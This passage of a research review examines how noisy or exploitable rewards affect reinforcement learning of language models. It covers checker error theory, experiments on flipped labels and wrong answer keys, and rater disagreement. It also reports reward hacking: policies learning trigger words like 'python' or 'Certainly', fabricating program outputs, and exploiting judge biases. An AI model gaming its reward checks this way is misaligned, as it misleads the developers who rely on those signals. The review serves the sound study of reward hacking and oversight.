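2. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the lead becomes J/σ.
3. With a learning rate of η, p then changes at a rate of −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

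Apart from the minus sign and J, everything in the last formula is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and spread if J is negative. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers on average.

Suppose half of the policy's answers are wrong. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. With this checker, the share of wrong answers falls at a rate of 0.088η, about 70% as fast as with a perfect checker. A checker that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of −0.1, and the share of wrong answers rises at a rate of 0.013η. Both checkers accept 55% of all answers, so a developer who saw only the acceptance rate couldn't tell them apart.

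According to the theory, without a KL penalty, errors affect only the speed of training as long as J stays positive. With a J of 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J, so errors also affect the final result. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of a right answer are multiplied by e^(J/τ). If the policy starts out right 13% of the time and τ is 0.2, it ends up right 96% of the time with a perfect checker but only 40% of the time when J is 0.3.

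Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model that was learning to write Python programs. They reversed the checker's verdicts at random and used no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
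| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up. Accuracy fell surprisingly far at J = −0.1, given how little it rose at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that some responses had grown too long and been cut off, which gave them a reward of 0 even if they were heading toward a correct answer.

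The two checkers with a J of 0.3 gave slightly different results, which the formula may explain. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, while the one with only false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards vary less when nearly all of them are 0, so σ is smaller with the first checker, and the formula predicts that training with it is more than twice as fast. The prediction reverses once nearly all answers are right, but accuracy never got that high in these runs.

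### Randomly reversed test results

Plesner and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems with three tests each. In their main runs, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that they would reverse every test result for every response to it. The score below is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems late in training. Before training it was 0.487.

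| Chance of reversal | J | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied widely) |

Noise of up to 20% reduced performance by less than a point, and 30% noise reduced it by about two. Because each noise level had only three to six runs, the true losses could be a few points larger. Learning got much worse only as J approached zero.

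Reversing the rewards for a whole group of responses to a problem is unusually mild noise, because all the comparisons within the group are either correct or exactly reversed. The best score was 0.900 with a clean reward and 0.891 when each group had a 10% chance of reversal. It fell to 0.864 when each response had its own 10% chance of reversal, and to 0.854 when each test result did. These two finer-grained kinds of noise had only two runs each, but raters' mistakes probably resemble them more closely, because a rater who misreads one response doesn't usually misread all the others.

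Some of the improvement may also have little to do with programming skill. Responses without a properly marked block of code always lost a quarter of a point, however noisy the rest of the reward was. The untrained model often reached its length limit before answering, so it could raise its score a lot just by learning to finish.

In two further runs, an AI judge predicted whether each program would pass its tests, without running it. The best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one. Randomly reversing 40% of the groups did less damage than the smaller judge, leaving a best score of 0.817. With the smaller judge, the policy's true score peaked early and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising, as in overoptimization. Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge and didn't establish whether the policy had found a particular exploit.

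### Fixed errors in the answer key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained a math model on problems with wrong answer keys. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Five modified training algorithms, some designed to cope with noise, did little to help.

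Their wrong keys were mistakes the model itself had made, and each key stayed the same throughout training. On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. If 20% of wrong answers match, J for that problem is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and it stays negative each time the problem comes up. Random reversals at a rate of 20%, by contrast, leave J at 0.6 on every problem.

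If a tenth of the keys are wrong in this way and the rest are perfect, the average J is still 0.88, even though training pushes the policy in the wrong direction on a tenth of the problems. The model also received 149% more reward when all the keys were wrong than when they were right, because the wrong keys rewarded mistakes it already tended to make.

Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct.

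They also studied real human errors, finding and correcting mistakes in 372 of 600 examples in which people had translated a question into a database query. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is probably the closest of these experiments to persistent human error in ratings, although the errors came from people writing faulty reference answers rather than being fooled by a response.

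### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the problem or response, such as a particular word. This distinction is close to the one between redrawn noise and persistent error.

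They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, with one kind of checker error in each run. The models initially got 20.6% and 16.2% of problems right. After training, their accuracy was:

| The checker's error | Qwen | OLMo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
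| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

With the format error, the policy learned to write its answers differently. The plateaus occurred because nearly every response was eventually close enough or contained "Certainly", so the checker accepted almost all of them and GRPO had few differences in reward left to learn from.

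The two words had such different effects because of what the policies wrote along with them. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, made up its output, and gave that as the answer.

Egashira and colleagues argue that neither the error rate nor J, measured before training, predicts these outcomes. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a J of 0.5, yet training still worked. The "python" error affected few responses at first, so J was close to 1, and training failed completely. A checker that rejected every answer in English had a J near 0 at the start, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. Another test compared a checker that accepted near misses in both directions with checkers that accepted only those that were too high or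 only those that were too low. The one-directional checkers accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with them produced worse policies.

This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, because Rad and colleagues allow J to change during training. Once every response contains "python", the checker accepts right and wrong answers alike, so J is zero. But a developer who measures J before training can't predict that it will fall to zero.

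To find out what does predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times, with a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Two properties of the phrase mattered. One was how often the model already used it. The other was its *conditional advantage*, which is positive if responses containing the phrase are right more often than the model's other responses, and negative if they are right less often. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

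| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the policy repeated its instructions over and over. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with the correct reasoning. A rare phrase associated with wrong answers did little harm, since the policy learned to solve the problems without it.

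The initial frequency probably matters because a reliable trigger, which the checker always accepts, earns the same reward as a right answer. Rad and colleagues found that when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start.

Less reliable triggers were much less harmful. When "python" worked half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell before starting to recover after about 100 steps. Responses with "python" were nearly always wrong, so they earned about 0.5 or 0.8 on average, and a policy could earn more by solving the problems once it was right often enough. Making "Certainly" less reliable also helped, because correct answers then still raised the reward.

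When a model is trained on single anonymous ratings, a trick that fools half the raters is equivalent to a trigger that works half the time. Differences between raters can therefore protect against a trick that ruins the answer, as long as honest answers get more approval than answers that use the trick.

Occasional use of a perfect checker also helped. With one on every tenth step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued, though preventing the collapse with "python" took one on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

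### Test suites that let wrong programs through

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately. Real test suites also have persistent errors, because a few tests can't catch every bug. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered study, whose main analyses were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained the same small programming model with rewards from either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred extra tests per problem.

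After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points behind on new problems. The upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, which made training look more successful than it was. About half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

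The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This quick check predicted quite well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

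These errors were as persistent as Zhu and Kang's wrong keys but did far less harm, and the difference in J may be one reason. Weak tests still accept right programs, so J is 0.5 even if they also accept half of the wrong ones, whereas a wrong key rejects right answers, which makes J negative. Weak tests also gave the policy no general trick to learn. The word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually fails the tests for another.

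Zhang found similar patterns in two other model families. All the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable model might still find a general way to fool weak tests.

### Whether the policy can find and repeat the error

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, including the five described here. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. On this view, the findings of Plesner and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhu and Kang, because the two groups studied different kinds of noise.

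In several studies in the review, policies found such errors without any help. One AI judge tended to accept responses that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In a third study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

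Random errors can still harm training. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

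Checkers can also get worse as the policy gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. The same may happen with human raters. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

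The evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the review's 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The review mostly leaves out reward models based on human preferences, so applying its conclusion to human raters is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one.

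## Measured disagreement among raters and its part in overoptimization

Preference data have no correct answers to check ratings against, so developers can usually gauge noise only by measuring how often raters agree. Published agreement rates range from just above 50% to about 80%. These rates don't show how many ratings are mistakes. They also don't show how the mistakes affect the policy, which matters because an error in a fixed dataset can mislead it throughout training.

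### What the published figures measure

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports how often its paid raters agreed with one another. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reports how often crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers, so its figure includes any difference in standards between the two groups. *AlpacaFarm* also measured agreement among real crowdworkers, comparing each one with the majority of three others.

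Many large datasets can't be used to measure disagreement among raters, because only one person judged each pair of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, so it had to discard most of one dataset. Recent figures therefore tend to come from smaller samples. *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data automatically, had people and AI models judge 300 pairs of responses. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, asked raters to select every acceptable reply. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three AI judges with people and with one another.

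| Source | Who or what it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two paid raters | 73% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | A crowdworker and a researcher | 63% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | A crowdworker and the majority of three others | 66% |
| *TaP* | Two people | nearly 80% |
| *TaP* | Two AI models | over 90% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two people | 56% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | An AI judge and the majority of people | 72% |
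| *PairPref* | Two raters' full lists of acceptable replies | 62% |
| *Automated Concept Discovery* | An AI judge and a person | about 70% |
| *Automated Concept Discovery* | Two AI judges | about 80% |

Raters tend to agree more often with a majority than with one other person, because a majority vote removes some of the noise. The crowdworkers' 66% agreement with a majority therefore corresponds to between 61% and 66% agreement between two individuals, depending on whether they disagreed a little about every question or a lot about some. The researchers had also picked crowdworkers whose judgments matched their own, so a less selected group would probably agree less.

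The same effect makes the AI judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* look better than it is. If two people agree 56% of the time, one person can match the majority of the others at most 67% of the time. The judge's lead over a typical person may therefore be as small as 5 points, though the table seems to show 16.

Raters also agree by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

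For two responses in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. In one check in *PairPref*, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. But both gave the same one answer to nearly every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.01. Raters who approve almost everything will agree about an exploit whether or not they notice it.

AI judges agree with one another more than with people, which could mean that they are more careful than people or that they share errors. All three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favored whichever response came second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. This bias makes judges agree more often when they see the responses in the same order. The bias is persistent, but a policy can't choose where its response appears, so if developers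 randomize the order, the bias affects training in the same way as noise that is redrawn each time.

### Why 73% agreement has several explanations

Suppose that two raters agree 73% of the time. Perhaps every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

and e is 16%. But perhaps nobody makes mistakes, and 84% of raters prefer one kind of response while 16% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is also 0.73. Or everyone may agree on 46% of comparisons and toss a coin on the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

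A majority of five raters is right 97% of the time if the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, but if it comes from a split of opinion, the majority vote just overrides the 16% who hold the minority view. These calculations also can't be used to detect a weakness that every rater shares, such as being fooled by a confident tone, because it causes no disagreement.

Asking the same rater the same question twice helps to separate noise from differences of opinion. Let s be the share of raters whose stable view is the more common one, and suppose that s and e are the same for every comparison. Then

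2 × (agreement with oneself) − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

2 × (agreement between raters) − 1 = (1 − 2e)² × (2s − 1)²

Suppose different raters agree 73% of the time. If each rater repeats their own choices 73% of the time, all raters hold the same opinion and all the disagreement is noise. If they always repeat their choices, the error rate is 0 and opinion splits 84 to 16. If they repeat them 80% of the time, the error rate is 11% and opinion splits 94 to 6.

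*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which fits an error rate of 20% per judgment. They repeated 59% of the choices they had first called slight and 74% of the others. An error rate of 20% is enough to explain much of the disagreement in the table. But with so small a sample, the true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The raters were also judging how a chatbot used its memory of them, which may be harder than judging ordinary answers.

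Larger datasets also show a lot of inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful requests are, the figure was 36%. One PRISM annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

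Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the content was identical but the scores differed this much. In 25 cases, they saw nothing in the content that anyone could have a stable preference about, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model may seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

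An inconsistent rater's errors don't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Some of this bias may come from the 0-to-100 scale. Random answers average about 50, so they pull down the score of a request that deserves 90, and an annotator who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In either case, collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

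Wording also affected scores. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. A policy controls the wording of its responses, so if many raters react to that wording in the same way, the policy can learn which words they like.

Repeated ratings can also make a systematic error look random. If exhaustion makes every rater more lenient, someone who judges a response once when rested and once when exhausted will seem merely inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats the recorded preference as an average over such states. If exhaustion is common for months, its effect stays in the average, even when each rater's exhaustion is unrelated to anyone else's. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from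 content moderation rather than from comparing responses.

Some disagreement involves no error. Chua and colleagues let Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. The third response was the single winner for only 14 of the 107 prompts, yet a majority accepted it for 73. Raters who must choose between two acceptable answers will often choose differently, and counting these differences as mistakes makes the data look noisier than they are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* lists noise estimates of up to nearly 50% for public preference datasets. Labels with that much random error would be almost useless, so at least some of the estimated noise is probably legitimate disagreement.

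### Simulated raters with and without random flips

The clearest evidence that noisy ratings can harm training comes from *AlpacaFarm*. *AlpacaFarm* trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then tried to replace the crowdworkers with cheaper simulated raters.

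Their simulator has 13 annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT, and four use an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Two of the GPT-4 annotators are instructed to prefer long or short responses. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels at random. They compared this simulator with a single GPT-4 prompt with no reversed labels, which gave nearly the same answer every time.

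They measured variability as the share of labels that differed from the majority of three other labels on the same pair. They then looked for *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses win fewer comparisons. To optimize harder, they trained the policy for longer or picked the best-scoring response from a larger set.

| Source of the labels | Variability | Overoptimization |
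|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, 25% of labels flipped | – | Apparently, but weaker |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 0.10 | No |

The researchers attribute most of the overoptimization to the flips. Varying the annotators made it worse when there were also flips, but didn't cause it alone. They tested flip rates of 0, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Overoptimization first appeared at 25% and generally got worse at higher rates.

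The researchers chose a 25% flip rate for the simulator because it was the lowest rate that reproduced the decline they had seen with human labels. The experiment therefore shows that random flips can cause such a decline, but not that they caused it in the human data. The crowdworkers' variability lies between the simulator's variability with flips and without them, which is at least consistent with random flips having caused the decline in the human data too.

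The single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the training labels and judged the trained policy, so the win rate would have kept rising even if the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4. The steady rise therefore shows that the reward model imitated GPT-4 well, but it doesn't show much about whether GPT-4 judged well. Similarly, crowdworkers judged the policies trained on crowdworkers' labels, so a weakness they all shared couldn't have lowered the win rate. The decline must have come from differences between the reward model and the people it was meant to imitate.

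To compare the labels by a common standard, the researchers had crowdworkers judge several policies against Davinci003:

| How the researchers trained the policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Example answers only | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on the noisy simulator | 43% |

Each win rate for the main policies has a standard error of just under 2 points, so training on the noisy simulator brought no measurable improvement over the starting model. Training on the consistent labels from GPT-4 did bring a measurable improvement. *AlpacaFarm* describes this as a tradeoff in which training on a more realistic simulator produces a worse policy.

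Human labels varied far more than GPT-4's but still produced the best policy, most likely because the judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the raters, so the labels reflected the judges' tastes. The crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators had similar preferences. After training on feedback, responses were typically about twice as long. Flipping labels at random weakens these preferences but doesn't reverse them, so the policy can still learn them.

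### How a random error becomes a lasting one

Noise that is redrawn with each rating averages out only while training keeps collecting new ratings, because a fixed reward model repeats whatever errors it has learned. *AlpacaFarm* flipped labels at random, but only once, and fitted a reward model to the resulting dataset, so no rater could correct the flipped labels during training.

Suppose there are 1,000 rare flaws that a response can have, and raters prefer a response with any one of them only 10% of the time. If 25% of labels are flipped, the flawed response wins 30% of the time. This is still a clear minority, so with unlimited data the reward model would learn to penalize every flaw. A finite dataset may contain only a few comparisons for each flaw, and the flawed response will sometimes win most of them by luck. The average number of flaws for which this happens is:

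| Comparisons per flaw | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 163 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |

With five comparisons per flaw, the flips raise the number of flaws that look like improvements from 9 to 163. None of these flaws fools most raters. They raise the reward model's score only because of which labels happened to be flipped. Training on those labels turns redrawn noise into a persistent error in the reward model, so the flaws raise the score every time and a policy can learn to produce them.

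A real reward model generalizes from similar responses rather than keeping a separate tally for each flaw, and this averages out some of the flips. But large networks can also memorize individual labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorize wrong ones.

Optimization then selects for these errors. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the reward model has often overrated the highest-scoring response.

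For example, suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses accurately, and their quality varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 point. One response in 1,000 is of an unusual kind with a quality of −1. The reward model has seen few of these, so its errors on them have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer always picks the highest-scoring response, the results are roughly as follows:

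| Responses to pick from | Chance of picking an unusual one | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 81% | −0.1 |

Quality rises at first because the reward model scores most responses accurately. It collapses once the developer searches widely enough to find the few responses that the model badly overrates, even though the winning score keeps rising.

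Khalaf and colleagues proved that for a broad class of selection methods, including this one, true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, as it does here, or keep rising if high scores remain trustworthy. Liu and colleagues see a similar problem in selective inference, where a researcher searches a dataset for striking results and then tests them on the same data.

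New ratings would expose the error. In the example with 1,000 flaws, 70% of new labels would go against the flawed response, even with the same flip rate. A developer who regularly collects ratings of the latest policy's responses and retrains the reward model on them can therefore average out more of the noise. *AlpacaFarm* did not retrain any of its reward models this way.

### Later experiments with added noise

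*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) replaces human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, sometimes with 25% of the labels reversed, and then picked the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. Without the reversed labels, they found it difficult to observe overoptimization with this method, in line with the earlier result.

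They also trained each reward model five times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The five versions gave similar scores when the labels were clean but differed much more when 25% of the labels were flipped, as one would expect if noisy labels leave many scores uncertain. Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization with noisy labels, probably because all five models had learned from the same flipped labels.

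The resulting policies rambled. When the researchers asked one of them for the nearest airport to Seattle, it named the right one and then kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward long answers regardless of content. Random label flips affect long and short answers alike, so they can't have created a preference for length, but they may have hidden some of the evidence that rambling is bad.

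Overoptimization doesn't require label noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose method Coste and colleagues adopted, had observed it with perfectly clean labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also reports it without flipped labels and links it to unfamiliar responses, meaning those with at least one word choice that was implausible given the reward model's training data. In one run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving familiar responses but only 58% of those involving unfamiliar ones. The gaps in two other runs were 9 and 16 points. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on, so the policy was moving towards the responses on which the reward model was least accurate.

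Flipped labels seem to make overoptimization worse. Khalaf and colleagues saw true quality decline even without added noise, but it declined more with 25% noise and with less training data. Both effects fit the example of the 1,000 flaws, where flips and small samples each increase the number of flaws that look like improvements. In the 2025 study on unfamiliar responses, flipping 15% of labels also lowered real reward for every method.

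Standard tests of reward models may not reveal the damage from noisy labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that when 25% of labels were random, average accuracy on the widely used RewardBench test fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. This noise is milder than it sounds, since a random label is often correct by luck. But the test also uses a fixed set of responses, while optimization pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model gets wrong. A reward model could be wrong about 163 rare flaws and lose hardly any accuracy on a test that seldom includes them.

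Uniform flips probably overstate the harm done by real mistakes in one respect, because they reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones. In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters changed 41% of their slight preferences and 26% of the others, and mistaking a slightly worse response for a better one does little damage. In another respect uniform flips understate the harm, because they aren't biased toward any particular kind of response, whereas at least some of the inconsistency in human ratings is.

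The experiments are also small by the standards of 2026. The policy in *AlpacaFarm* learned from 10,000 comparisons, mostly of answers to simple one-turn requests, and Coste and colleagues used reward models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models and more data reduce overoptimization, so recorded noise may matter less to developers with large reward models and plenty of data. But those developers may also optimize much harder, which makes the policy more likely to find whatever errors remain. With more data, the reward model would also learn the crowdworkers' preference for long answers more accurately.

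## Aggregation rules and rater assignment that make exploits harder

Averaging can hide the objection of the one rater who isn't fooled. A developer who keeps raters' scores separate, or at least estimates how much they vary, can use a rule that gives such objections more weight. Developers can also control who rates a response and what information about the raters is available to the policy beforehand.

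### Five raters and three responses

Suppose that five raters, one of them an expert, score responses from 0 to 1. An honest answer gets 0.7 from everyone. One exploit gets 0.95 from four raters and 0.1 from the expert, who sees through it. Another exploit fools all five and gets 0.95 from each. Five rules would score these responses as follows:

| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit that fools four | Exploit that fools all five |
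|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

For the exploit that fools four of the five raters, the variance is (4 × 0.17² + 0.68²)/5 = 0.116 and the standard deviation is 0.34. The mean and the median rank this exploit above the honest answer, while the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty rank it below. Subtracting half the variance isn't quite enough to put the honest answer first, since the multiplier would have to exceed 0.69. Every rule ranks the exploit that fools all five raters above the honest answer, because it causes no disagreement.

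The minimum is also sensitive to random mistakes. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of giving 0.1 by accident. At least one of five raters will do so 41% of the time, so the honest answer's average minimum falls to 0.45. With 25 raters it falls to 0.14, barely above the exploit's 0.1, so adding raters makes the minimum less useful even though it makes the mean more accurate.

### Distributional preference learning

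These rules need several scores for each response, but most preference datasets contain one anonymous comparison per pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, designed distributional preference learning for such data. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

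where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

The model can learn σ from anonymous comparisons because a divisive response has less predictable results. If two responses both have a σ of 0.5, the one that is better by 1 point wins 92% of the time. If the better one has a σ of 2 instead, it wins only 69% of the time. A divisive response also beats better rivals more often than an equally good but less divisive response would.

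A large σ can come from stable differences between raters or from noise that is redrawn with each rating, and the method doesn't separate the two. That may not matter much here, because a policy can exploit both, the second by making weak answers hard to judge. A developer can discourage both exploits by scoring each response at a low percentile of its ratings instead of at the mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model received no label showing which standard applied to which comparison. They then gave it pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot help with something harmful. The categorical version in the table gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores instead of using a bell curve.

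| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low percentile, because predicting a range and then using its mean did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model. Using the low percentile reduced accuracy on ordinary requests only slightly, whereas the model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance.

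The test used fixed pairs of responses, not a policy trained on the new scores. Training a policy on the 1st percentile would favor responses that score well by both standards, including exploits that fool both kinds of rater. The disagreement came from two different sets of instructions, which probably divide raters more sharply than differences in taste or gullibility do.

### Ensembles of reward models

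Another approach is to train several reward models and measure their disagreement, which is different from disagreement among raters. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their models on the same pooled labels, so the models disagreed mainly where the data didn't determine the score. If plenty of comparisons show that 80% of raters like an exploit and 20% object, all five models will learn roughly the same score for it, and taking the minimum of the five scores will change little. Such an ensemble can catch the reward model's own mistakes, but it can't recover objections that pooling has averaged away.

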